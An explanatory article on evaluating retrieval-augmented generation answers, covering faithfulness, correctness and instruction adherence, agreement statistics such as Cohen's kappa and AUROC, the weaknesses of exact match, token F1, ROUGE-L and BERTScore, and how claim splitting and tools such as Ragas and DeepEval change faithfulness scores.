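# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation: faithfulness, instruction adherence, similarity metrics and LLM discriminators

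## What is graded in a RAG answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. Organisations use it to answer questions from documents the model wasn't trained on, such as a shop's returns policy or a database of case law. Evaluating a RAG system means scoring its answers, and the scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with a careful human reader's judgement.

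Retrieval alone does not make answers reliable. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 legal queries to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised as avoiding hallucination. Between 17% and 33% of each tool's answers made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

### How a RAG system works

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages and indexes them, often twice, once by keyword and once by embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings). When a question arrives, the system may reword it or split it into parts. It then pulls a broad set of candidate passages from the index, re-orders them with a slower and more accurate model, and puts the best few into a prompt. The language model writes an answer from that prompt, ideally with citations,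 and the system logs the exchange. This is roughly the seven-stage pipeline in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Magesh and colleagues reduce it to two steps, retrieval and generation.

Retrieval and generation can each fail without the other failing. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system may retrieve irrelevant passages and still guess the right answer, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it.

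A grader may then have up to five texts to work with:

- the question;
- the instructions, meaning the operator's and user's rules on content, form and scope;
- the context, meaning the retrieved passages the model received for this question;
- the answer;
- a reference answer, which someone has accepted as right.

Few evaluations have all five. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, logs the question, answer, context and reference answer, but not the instructions, so nobody could use that log alone to grade whether an answer followed them. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 983 test items built from a company's real queries. Each item has a question, a set of instructions and a bundle of documents, but no reference answer, because the questions are open-ended. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) covers grading without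 reference answers, which uses only the output and its context.

Scores with similar names can be based on different texts. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) uses one language model to give each answer five scores. The model scores relevance from only the question and the answer, coherence from the context and the answer, and correctness from the reference answer, the answer and the context. Before comparing two scores, it helps to know which texts each one was based on.

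### Three comparisons

A small invented case shows what each comparison picks up.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Customers may return opened headphones within 14 days and unopened ones within 30. Refunds take 5 working days. |
| Question | How long do I have to return opened headphones? |
| Instructions | Use only the passages; write at most two sentences; cite the passage. |
| Reference answer | 14 days |
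| Answer A | You have 14 days to return opened headphones. |
| Answer B | 30 days. |
| Answer C | You have 14 days to return opened headphones. Refunds arrive within ten days. |

Faithfulness, which many tools call groundedness, is how well the context supports the answer, whether or not the answer is true. Graders usually split the answer into individual claims and count how many the context supports. Correctness is how well the answer agrees with the reference answer. Instruction adherence is how well the answer follows the instructions.

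| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness | Instruction adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 claims supported | agrees | 2 of 3 rules met (no citation) |
| B | 0 of 1 claims supported | disagrees | 2 of 3 rules met (no citation) |
| C | 1 of 2 claims supported | agrees | 1 of 3 rules met (no citation, and a figure from outside the passages) |

The verdicts on answers B and C need some defence. Answer B is two words, so a grader has to use the question to complete it as "opened headphones can be returned within 30 days" before checking it. The context contradicts that claim, but a check for matching words would still find the figure 30 there. The second sentence of answer C arguably follows from the policy, since five working days normally fit inside ten calendar days. The verdict in the table is stricter because the passage gives a different figure and the customer would come away with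 the wrong one. Human raters can easily disagree about a sentence like this.

An answer can pass any one of the comparisons and fail the other two. If a pass requires every claim to have support and every rule to hold, answer C passes on correctness alone. The reply "Refunds take 5 working days" is faithful, but it misses the reference answer and lacks a citation. The reply "You have 30 days to return opened headphones (returns policy)" takes its figure from the passages, stays within two sentences and cites its source, so it meets the instructions while being unfaithful and wrong. (A strict grader might count the misreading as a breach of "use only the passages" too. That rule overlaps with faithfulness.)

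Real systems also give correct answers that their sources don't fully support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) describes a model that was asked where the band One Direction are from. It answered London, England, which matched the reference answer, and added Mullingar, which is also true but had no support in the passage. Magesh and colleagues give a more serious, hypothetical example in which a response makes a correct statement about the right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on another subject.

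A faithful answer can still be wrong, as answer A would be if the shop had changed its policy last month and the index still held the old page. An answer can also be faithful because it contains almost no information. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document fully supports this answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check whether an answer addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it does not.

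Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), who work at the software vendor Yellow.ai, provide the best evidence on instruction adherence in *The Instruction Gap*. They ran 13 models on 600 business queries and counted rule violations separately from accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini had fewer violations than GPT-4.1-mini (812 against 1,077) but was right less often (78% against 86%). The two measures overlap by definition, since a correct answer must include "following all instructions". Their grading model can hardly have applied that requirement, though, because even the best system averaged more than one violation per query, and 88% of its answers still counted as correct.

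Researchers in this literature define their terms differently. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithfulness" to mean that the model actually drew on the document it cites. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may write the answer from memory and then attach a passage that agrees. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Grading the finished text cannot detect this, because the text would be the same if the model had used the passage. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than most, requiring support from law that governs the question, so an accurate summary of an inapplicable case fails.

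### The forms a score takes

Some scores are either 0 or 1, such as exact match, which is 1 if the answer equals a reference string after normalising details such as capitals and punctuation. Answer A scores 0 because "14 days" is only part of its sentence. Other scores are graded. Half of answer C's claims are supported, so its faithfulness is 0.5. Similarity metrics, which measure how close two texts are in words or in embedding space, are also graded. Setting a threshold turns a graded score into a pass or fail. Answer C passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

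The way instruction adherence is scored can change the result a great deal, so a single score is incomplete. Miao and colleagues reported it both as the share of rules an answer meets and as a score of 1 if the answer meets every rule and 0 otherwise. On questions with noisy retrieval, their best model met 83.8% of the individual rules, but only 26.8% of its answers met every rule.

An LLM discriminator, which most papers call an LLM judge, is a language model that reads an answer with its evidence and returns a verdict or score. It can make any of the three comparisons, depending on whether its prompt contains the context, the reference answer or the instructions. Cheng and colleagues ask two discriminators for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the whole answer is supported, and average the results, because models tend to favour their own output. Muhamed asks for a score from 0 to 100 and divides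 it by 100.

### Measuring agreement with people

Before relying on a grader, whether a formula or a discriminator, evaluators compare its outputs with a gold set, which is a set of examples that people have labelled. Several statistics can summarise this comparison, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the grader.

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and human reviewers reach the same verdict. If the reviewers judge 90 of 100 answers faithful, a grader that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 unfaithful answers.

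Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the product of the two sides' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. The people pass 90% and the grader passes 100%, so p_e = 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

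Another grader passes 85 of the 90 faithful answers and fails 5 of the 10 unfaithful ones. Its raw agreement is also 90%, but p_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of 0/1 labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the faithful answers that the grader passes, TN the unfaithful ones it fails, FP the unfaithful ones it passes and FN the faithful ones it fails. The working grader scores 0.44 here too, because it passes exactly as many answers as the people do. When those counts differ, the two statistics can too. For the grader that passes everything, the formula divides by zero, and software usually reports 0. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) sensibly reports accuracy, kappa and Matthews correlation together for yes-or-no hallucination labels.

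*Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends treating kappa as the main figure. However, its example pairs raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 with a kappa near 0.48 and wrongly attributes the gap to a chance rate of about one third. That chance rate would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78; a kappa of 0.48 would need a chance rate above 0.6. The advice to report both numbers still holds. Miao and colleagues report that their discriminator agreed with people on 88% of 150 samples, with a kappa of 0.77. Its raw agreement is lower than that of the grader that passes everything, even though it is a far better grader.

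Kappa's weakness, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) stresses, is that it depends on how common each class is. Suppose the working grader sees 1,000 answers, of which only 10 are unfaithful. At the same hit rates, it passes 935 of the 990 faithful answers and fails 5 of the 10 unfaithful ones. Raw agreement rises to 94%, but kappa drops to 0.13. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does not report kappa for its lopsided validation sets. It reports PABAK (a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias) and Gwet's AC1 instead. But on the original 100 answers, these would give 0.80 and 0.89 to the grader that passes everything, and kappa was meant to prevent high scores for a grader that catches nothing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful answers passed and the share of unfaithful answers caught, gives that grader 0.5 and the working grader 0.72 on both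 sets of answers.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested candidate discriminators on 320 human-rated answers. Their percentages imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not. The most accurate candidate, at 80.9%, caught 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. One of the two candidates they chose caught 33 but wrongly failed 42 grounded answers. Its accuracy was 75.9%, below the 78.8% that would result from passing every answer. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.31 for this candidate and 0.19 for the most accurate one.

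Graded scores need other statistics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require a threshold. A value of 0.5 means the score separates good answers from bad ones no better than chance, and 1 means every good answer scores higher than every bad one.

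Rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. If people rank the headphone answers A, C, B and a metric ranks them A, B, C, two of the three pairs agree, so tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.5. Both have versions that allow for ties, which matter because 0/1 labels produce many ties.

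A rank correlation can be computed over individual answers or over whole systems. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared only four models, too few for a significant correlation between system rankings, so it used 1,200 individual answers instead. For correctness, GPT-4 as discriminator reached 0.67 on both rho and tau. The two values match because when both sets of scores contain only 0s and 1s, the tie-adjusted versions of rho and tau both equal the Matthews correlation.

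## Comparing the answer with a reference

Evaluators can measure correctness without a language model judge by comparing the answer with a reference. The simplest metrics compare characters or words, and others compare embeddings. These metrics take little compute and give repeatable results, and researchers still use them. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) report exact match and token F1 alongside faithfulness in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a study of 450 RAG configurations.

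### Exact match and containment

Normalising and comparing the strings for exact match usually takes three steps:

1. Put the answer in lower case, delete punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse repeated spaces.
2. Do the same to the reference answer and to each of its aliases, which are other wordings that someone has accepted as right.
3. Score 1 if the answer now equals any of these strings, and 0 otherwise.

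*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists these steps and the changes that other languages need. Its multilingual version also removes Spanish and Arabic articles. It splits Chinese and Japanese text into characters, so word-overlap scores for Chinese and Japanese aren't comparable with those for other languages.

Small differences in normalisation change the score. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) describes only stripping and lowercasing the strings. If stripping removes only the surrounding whitespace, as it does by default in Python, "14 days." does not match "14 days" because of the full stop.

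Human answers often fail exact match too. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, collected at least three human answers to each test question and scored one of them against the others. Only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "movement of the" in "movement of the monsoon trough", where another answer was just "monsoon trough".

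Lexical containment is more lenient. It scores 1 if the normalised reference, or one of its aliases, occurs anywhere inside the normalised answer, so full-sentence answers are not penalised for extra words. The check should respect word boundaries, because "114 days" contains the string "14 days". Containment also passes any answer that mentions the right string, even if the answer says it is wrong.

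### Token F1 and ROUGE-L

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens (here, words), ignoring their order but counting repeats. Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to the form in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

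F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in answer + tokens in reference)

If there are several references, the highest F1 counts.

In the headphones example, the reference is "14 days", which has two tokens. Answer A, "You have 14 days to return opened headphones", has eight tokens and shares two with the reference. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. Answer B, "30 days", has two tokens and shares one, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. B is wrong but scores higher because it is short and contains "days", so no threshold on token F1 would pass A and fail B.

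The table adds answer C and three more replies.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | Containment | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days." | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A (one full sentence) | yes | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C (A plus a sentence on refunds) | yes | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| "Two weeks." | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B: "30 days." | no | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
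| "You have 30 days, not 14 days." | no | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Exact match accepts no wrong answers here, but it accepts only one of the four right ones. Containment accepts three of the four, but it also accepts the reply that explicitly negates the reference. With an alias list containing "two weeks" and "fourteen days", either measure would accept the fourth.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced it for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It replaces the count of shared tokens with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is that length divided by the number of tokens in the answer, and recall is the length divided by the number in the reference. Most software reports their harmonic mean.

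With a two-word reference, ROUGE-L usually equals token F1, as it does for every row of the table. The two can differ when the reference is longer. Suppose the reference is "opened within 14 days, unopened within 30" and the answer is "opened within 30 days, unopened within 14". The answer has both periods wrong, but it contains the same seven tokens as the reference, so token F1 is 1.00. The longest common subsequence has five words, so ROUGE-L is 5/7, or 0.71, which is still high for an answer with no correct facts.

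All of these measures give every word the same weight. Replacing "14" with "30" costs exactly as much as replacing "within" with "inside".

### BERTScore and embedding similarity

Embedding measures are meant to recognise paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars". Two older word-overlap metrics, BLEU and METEOR, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

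BERTScore first runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then computes the cosine similarity between every answer token and every reference token:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

BERTScore matches each token in the answer and the reference with the most similar token in the other text. Recall averages these similarities over the reference tokens, precision averages them over the answer tokens, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. An optional weighting makes rare words count more.

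Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on machine translation and image captioning, where a candidate and its reference are usually similar in length. In question answering, the reference may be two words and the answer three sentences. The extra tokens then have no close match in the reference, so precision falls much as it does in token F1.

Embedding similarity uses one vector for each whole text and takes the cosine between the two. *A-VERT* (2025) describes a version called SemScore and contrasts it with BERTScore, which aligns individual tokens. A single vector captures the topic and general sense of a text, so two answers that differ in one figure can have nearly identical vectors. (Scores of both kinds also bunch in a narrow part of their range, so a raw 0.8 means little by itself.)

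In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) show that similarity to a reference can differ widely from factual agreement with it. They scored five models on 200 questions about telecoms documents, using embedding similarity to the reference and a factual score for which GPT-4o-mini compared individual statements. Llama-SEA-LION had the second-highest similarity, 0.766, but the lowest factual score, 0.217. Qwen3 had the highest factual score, 0.380, with a similarity of 0.648. GPT-4o-mini's judgements in Khmer may be imperfect, but these rankings are a good reason not to report similarity as accuracy.

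### Changed numbers and negation

In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested which edits each metric can detect. They took 250 items from each of four question-answering datasets and had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the reference answers. Each rewrite targeted one of eight features, such as negation, synonyms, word order or numbers, and an unaltered version served as a control. They selected 500 variants by hand from up to 9,000 and checked whether each still agreed with the original.

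They then used AUROC to measure how reliably each metric scored rewrites that kept the meaning above rewrites that changed it. Embedding metrics did best overall, though the paper gives first place to the BERTScore variants in one passage and to embedding similarity in another. Token recall came last at 0.431. The results for particular kinds of rewrite varied far more:

| Kind of rewrite | Weak results (AUROC) | Strong results (AUROC) |
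|---|---|---|
| Numbers | token F1 0.111; embedding similarity 0.111 | faithfulness score 0.854 |
| Negation | BERTScore recall 0.297; BERTScore precision 0.381 | language model's verdict 0.695 |
| Indirect speech | token recall 0.094 | token precision 0.893 |
| Active or passive voice | token recall 0.184 | token precision 0.811 |
| Word order | token recall 0.406; BERTScore 0.416 to 0.444 | embedding similarity 0.705 |
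| Synonyms | fuzzy string matching 0.331 | language model's verdict 0.828; BERTScore recall 0.771 |

An AUROC of 0.111 is much worse than guessing and means that the wrong rewrites usually scored higher than the right ones. For example, if the reference is "Customers may return opened headphones within 14 days", changing 14 to 15 makes the answer wrong but leaves seven of the eight tokens intact, for a token F1 of 0.88. The faithful paraphrase "Opened headphones can go back for up to two weeks" shares only two tokens and scores 0.22. These metrics mostly measure how much the wording changed, so they penalize a faithful paraphrase more than a changed digit or an added "not".

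The direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact figures, since it follows from how the metrics work. A changed number nearly always changes the meaning, so the number group probably contains few rewrites that preserve it. The values 0.111 and 0.222 (for token precision) are one ninth and two ninths, which also suggests a small group.

### Wordy answers

Exact match and token F1 became popular when systems copied short spans from a passage, but chat models write sentences instead. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues tested both metrics on 1,200 answers that their annotators had judged. The annotators accepted 961 answers. Exact match accepted only 22% of those 961, and token F1 reached 0.5 on only 39%. (The paper later gives 39% as the share that F1 missed, but the median F1 of a correct answer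 was 0.33, so more than half must have fallen below 0.5.) Exact match accepted only one of the 239 wrong answers.

Adlakha and colleagues then looked at 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less. Of these, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. Another 11% answered open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, where the reference was one of many good answers.

Token recall, which ignores extra words, agreed with people better than any other word-based measure. These are the rank correlations with human verdicts:

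| Measure | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 |
| Containment | 0.53 |
| Token recall | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as discriminator | 0.67 |

The choice of measure reversed the ranking of two models. On Google search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, a model trained specifically for the task scored 46.6% on exact match, while Llama-2 scored 0.6%. On token recall, Llama-2 scored higher, 59.3% to 54.5%.

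Token recall did well in this study but came last in the perturbation study because the two studies used different kinds of reference. Adlakha and colleagues used mostly short references, which a correct long answer tends to repeat word for word. Mehta and colleagues compared rewritten answers with the originals, and a good paraphrase drops many of the original's words. Token recall is therefore suitable for comparing a long answer with a short reference, but not for comparing two long texts.

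Later work has confirmed the problem with length. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares exact match with an LLM discriminator on 171,228 answers. The discriminator accepted every exact match and a further 32% of all answers that did not match exactly. As the number of retrieved passages grew, the answers became longer, and exact match and token F1 gradually fell while token recall held steady. Token recall agreed closely with the discriminator, partly because the discriminator was prompted to accept answers that contain the reference.

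Changing the prompt alone can change token F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on questions about long conversations was 18.7% with one answering prompt and 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers. The same paper gives "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden". The score would be 0.50 under the normalisation in *SQuAD*, which drops "The".

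Token F1 can still be useful for comparing conditions that produce answers in a similar style. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measures how much RAG systems' scores drop when a user's question arrives in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. The average drop was 4.1 points under token F1 and 3.8 under an LLM discriminator, and the two measures of the drop correlated at 0.94 or higher across combinations of model, dataset and retriever. A team can probably rely on such a comparison if it changes only its retriever and answer lengths stay about the same, but probably not if it changes its prompt or model.

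### Recent tests against human labels

The most direct recent comparison is in *Revisiting NLI* by Balamurali and Cheng (2025). They collected 3,000 answers from five language models to questions from five datasets, and three people judged whether each answer matched the reference. They also tested natural language inference (NLI), in which a trained model estimates whether one text entails another, in this case whether the answer, read with the question, entails the reference. A combined version adds a containment flag and uses separate data to learn the weights of the two signals.

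| Measure | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| BEM (a small model trained to spot equivalent answers) | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o as discriminator | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| NLI | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| NLI plus containment | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The abstract gives 89.9% accuracy for the combined version, but the results give 84.5%. With either figure, a model small enough to run on modest hardware did about as well as GPT-4o. This shows that a measure that needs little compute can work well, but it is weak evidence about current discriminators because GPT-4o is now an old model.

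Balamurali and Cheng counted a graded score as a pass only if it exceeded 0.5, which makes token F1 and ROUGE-L look worse than they should. An answer containing both words of a two-word reference reaches 0.5 only if it has six words or fewer. The reported figures imply that about 73% of the 3,000 answers were correct and that token F1 passed only about 42, all of them correct. The test therefore mainly shows that 0.5 is the wrong threshold for answers written as sentences.

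Ilia and Aziz tried several thresholds on short factual questions, with 100 human-labelled answers for each model and question set pair. On trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, exact match was among the worst measures. ROUGE-L ranked in the middle at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.1 it was in the top group with the two LLM discriminators.

A threshold of 0.1 is very lenient. If the reference is a single word, any answer of up to 18 words that contains it will pass. This works for trivia because the reference is often a distinctive name, which a wrong answer is unlikely to include. On the headphones question, the same rule would pass answers A, B and C, because the word "days" alone is enough. The guidelines also favoured lenient measures, because they told annotators to accept a response that contained a reference answer and generally not to check its other claims.

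Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on measuring the uncertainty of language models. Of the 61 that judged correctness automatically, only 14 checked those judgments against human ones.

### Which measure to use

For short factual answers, exact match with a good alias list is a sensible first step. Answers that match are almost always correct, so only the rest need a closer look. Containment or token recall can sort those if the references are distinctive; otherwise, an NLI model or LLM discriminator can. Asking the system for terse answers also helps, provided real users would get terse answers too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates exact match's correlation with human judgement as "very high", but that rating is for systems that extract spans from a passage. For chat models, the correlation of 0.27 that Adlakha and colleagues found is a better guide.

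Numbers need a separate check. A short program can extract each value and unit, convert them to a common unit and compare them. "Two weeks" then matches "14 days" but not "30 days". Word overlap and embeddings are poor substitutes for this check. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of list-style answers, notes that ROUGE can give credit for a wrong year when the surrounding words match.

Names are hard to score by word overlap because a wrong name can share words with the right one. Against the reference "John Kennedy", the correct answer "John F Kennedy" fails both exact match and containment but has a token F1 of 0.80. The wrong answer "Robert Kennedy" has a token F1 of 0.50. Listing accepted aliases is more reliable than setting an F1 threshold, because the list shows which variants refer to the same person.

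If a question asks for several names or dates, it makes more sense to compare individual items than to compare the whole list as one string. *ListQA* pairs each predicted item with at most one reference item and computes precision and recall from the correct pairs. An answer that gives two of four required items and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The pairs can be graded by word overlap or by an LLM discriminator, which can match "title game" with "championship game".

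Long answers need an NLI model or an LLM discriminator. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tried replacing a discriminator with token F1 for deciding whether two answers were equivalent. The replacement did little harm on short names but more on free-form sentences, whose paraphrases share few words. Balamurali and Cheng say that their NLI method misses partly correct and multi-step answers. Their method also tests only whether the answer entails the reference, so an answer with extra claims can pass. Answer C entails "14 days" and would pass, even though its figure for refunds isn't in the returns policy. The reference answer doesn't mention refunds, so only a comparison with the retrieved passages can catch the unsupported figure.

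## Checking the answer against the retrieved passages

Scoring faithfulness requires only the question, the context and the answer. Because it needs no reference answer, a team can run it on live traffic, as Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* points out. Tools differ in how finely they split the answer into claims, what counts as a pass and which text they check against, so two tools can give the same answer very different scores.

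### Counting supported claims

The best-known version of the method comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. It has three steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer.
2. The model receives the context and the list of statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation, then a yes or no on whether the context supports it.
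3. A program divides the number of supported statements, |V|, by the number of all statements, |S|.

F = |V| / |S|

Answer C to the headphones question is "You have 14 days to return opened headphones. Refunds arrive within ten days." It yields two statements. The context supports the first, but the second fails on the strict reading used earlier, so F = 1/2 = 0.50. A more lenient checker would pass both, giving F = 1.00. In short answers, one debatable verdict can change the score substantially.

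The first step includes the question so that the model can turn fragments such as answer B, "30 days.", into full statements.

Ragas' current documentation, *Faithfulness*, keeps the same formula. In its worked example, the answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879", but the retrieved passage gives the date as 14 March. The passage supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.50. The formula weights every claim equally, including those the user didn't ask about.

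Splitting the answer into separate statements seems to help the checker. Es and colleagues compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, and their splitting method picked the same answer as people 95% of the time, against 72% for a direct rating from 0 to 10. However, the unfaithful answers came from a model that hadn't seen the passage, so they were probably easy to spot.

### How splitting changes the score

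Suppose a system answers, "You can return opened headphones within 14 days and unopened ones within 30, and refunds take ten working days." The two return periods are right, but the refund time is wrong.

| How the splitter divides the sentence | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| Two claims (returns; refunds) | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Three claims (opened; unopened; refunds) | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

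A splitter can also make one mistake count twice. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, split "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements, for the country, city and year. Checked against a passage that puts his birth in Germany in 1879, the answer would score 0.33. It would score 0.50 if the country and city were a single statement.

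Trivial claims raise the score. If the splitter adds three obvious statements to the headphones answer, such as "headphones can be opened", and the checker passes them all, the score rises from 2 of 3 to 5 of 6, or 0.83. Some splitters do produce such claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators judged how four methods had split 25 model responses, without knowing which method was which. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring long texts fact by fact, covered the content well, but its claims overlapped heavily and many were trivial.

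*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found the same problem in the final scores. FActScores for the same biographies varied across several methods of splitting them into claims. The paper warns that a higher score is not evidence of better splitting, and recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support.

Outright splitting mistakes seem to matter less. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, inspected 120 split segments and found problems in 11, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims. Only one misstated the original response, but 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. The second flaw could cause serious errors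 in RAG. For example, "They can go back within 30 days" is true if "they" means unopened headphones but false if it means opened ones.

There is no single best claim size. *CREDENCE* (2026) reviews earlier findings that finer splitting helped entailment-based checkers and that the best size depended on the checker. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

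Splitting an answer into more claims also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it passes each supported claim 95% of the time, with independent errors. A fully faithful answer with three claims then gets a perfect score 86% of the time, but one with ten claims does so only 60% of the time. The expected score is 0.95 in both cases, so the extra errors mainly affect teams that report the share of answers with no unsupported claims.

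Coarse splitting has a different drawback. Many answers tie because an answer with two claims, for example, can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. When Ispas and colleagues compared pairs of answers, they found enough ties that they reported three accuracies, one counting each tie as a loss, one as half a win and one as a win.

The number of claims also matters when averaging scores across answers. If one answer has nine claims, all supported, and another has one unsupported claim, the mean of the two scores is 0.50, but 90% of the claims are supported. Either figure can be useful if it is labeled. When comparing two systems, it is safest to use the same splitting model and prompt for both and to keep the extracted claims, which makes it possible to check whether a score difference comes from the answers or the splitter.

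### Unsupported claims and contradicted claims

A claim can fail to find support in two ways: the context may contradict it, or may contain nothing on the subject. Take this answer to the headphones question:

"You have 14 days to return opened headphones. Unopened ones can go back within 30 days. Refunds take ten working days. Return postage is free."

The context supports the first two claims, contradicts the third and doesn't mention postage. Ragas counts supported claims, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. DeepEval, another widely used tool, defines a claim as truthful in its *Faithfulness* documentation if it "does not contradict any facts" in the context. Only the refund claim fails under that rule, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. DeepEval has a setting that stops counting ambiguous claims as faithful, which should lower the score to 0.50, but it is off by default. A similar tool for the Elixir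 language, documented in HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, gives each claim one of three verdicts: "yes" if it is supported, "no" if it is contradicted and "idk" if the checker can't verify it.

DeepEval also lets users limit how many facts it extracts from the context before checking. If the limit excluded the fact about refunds, the refund claim would no longer contradict any extracted fact, and the score would rise to 1.00.

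The contradiction rule suits an operator who wants the model to add general knowledge and only needs to catch conflicts with the documents. It can fail completely as a measure of whether answers come from the documents. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used DeepEval to score five retrieval methods and a version that received no passages on 250 medical questions. The five methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on faithfulness, and the version without passages scored highest, at 0.978. Bal and Puhan explain that an answer can't contradict an empty context. Their prompt also told the model to reply that it had insufficient evidence when the documents didn't cover the question, so some replies from the version without passages may have made no factual claims.

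Descriptions of these tools are often unreliable on this point. The FAQ on DeepEval's page and the documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, both describe the metric as rewarding only supported claims. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) makes the opposite mistake. It says that Ragas only checks for direct contradictions, although the prompt that Es and colleagues published instructs the model to judge whether the context supports each statement. A quick way to find out what a tool measures is to give it an answer like the one about postage and look at the verdict on each claim.

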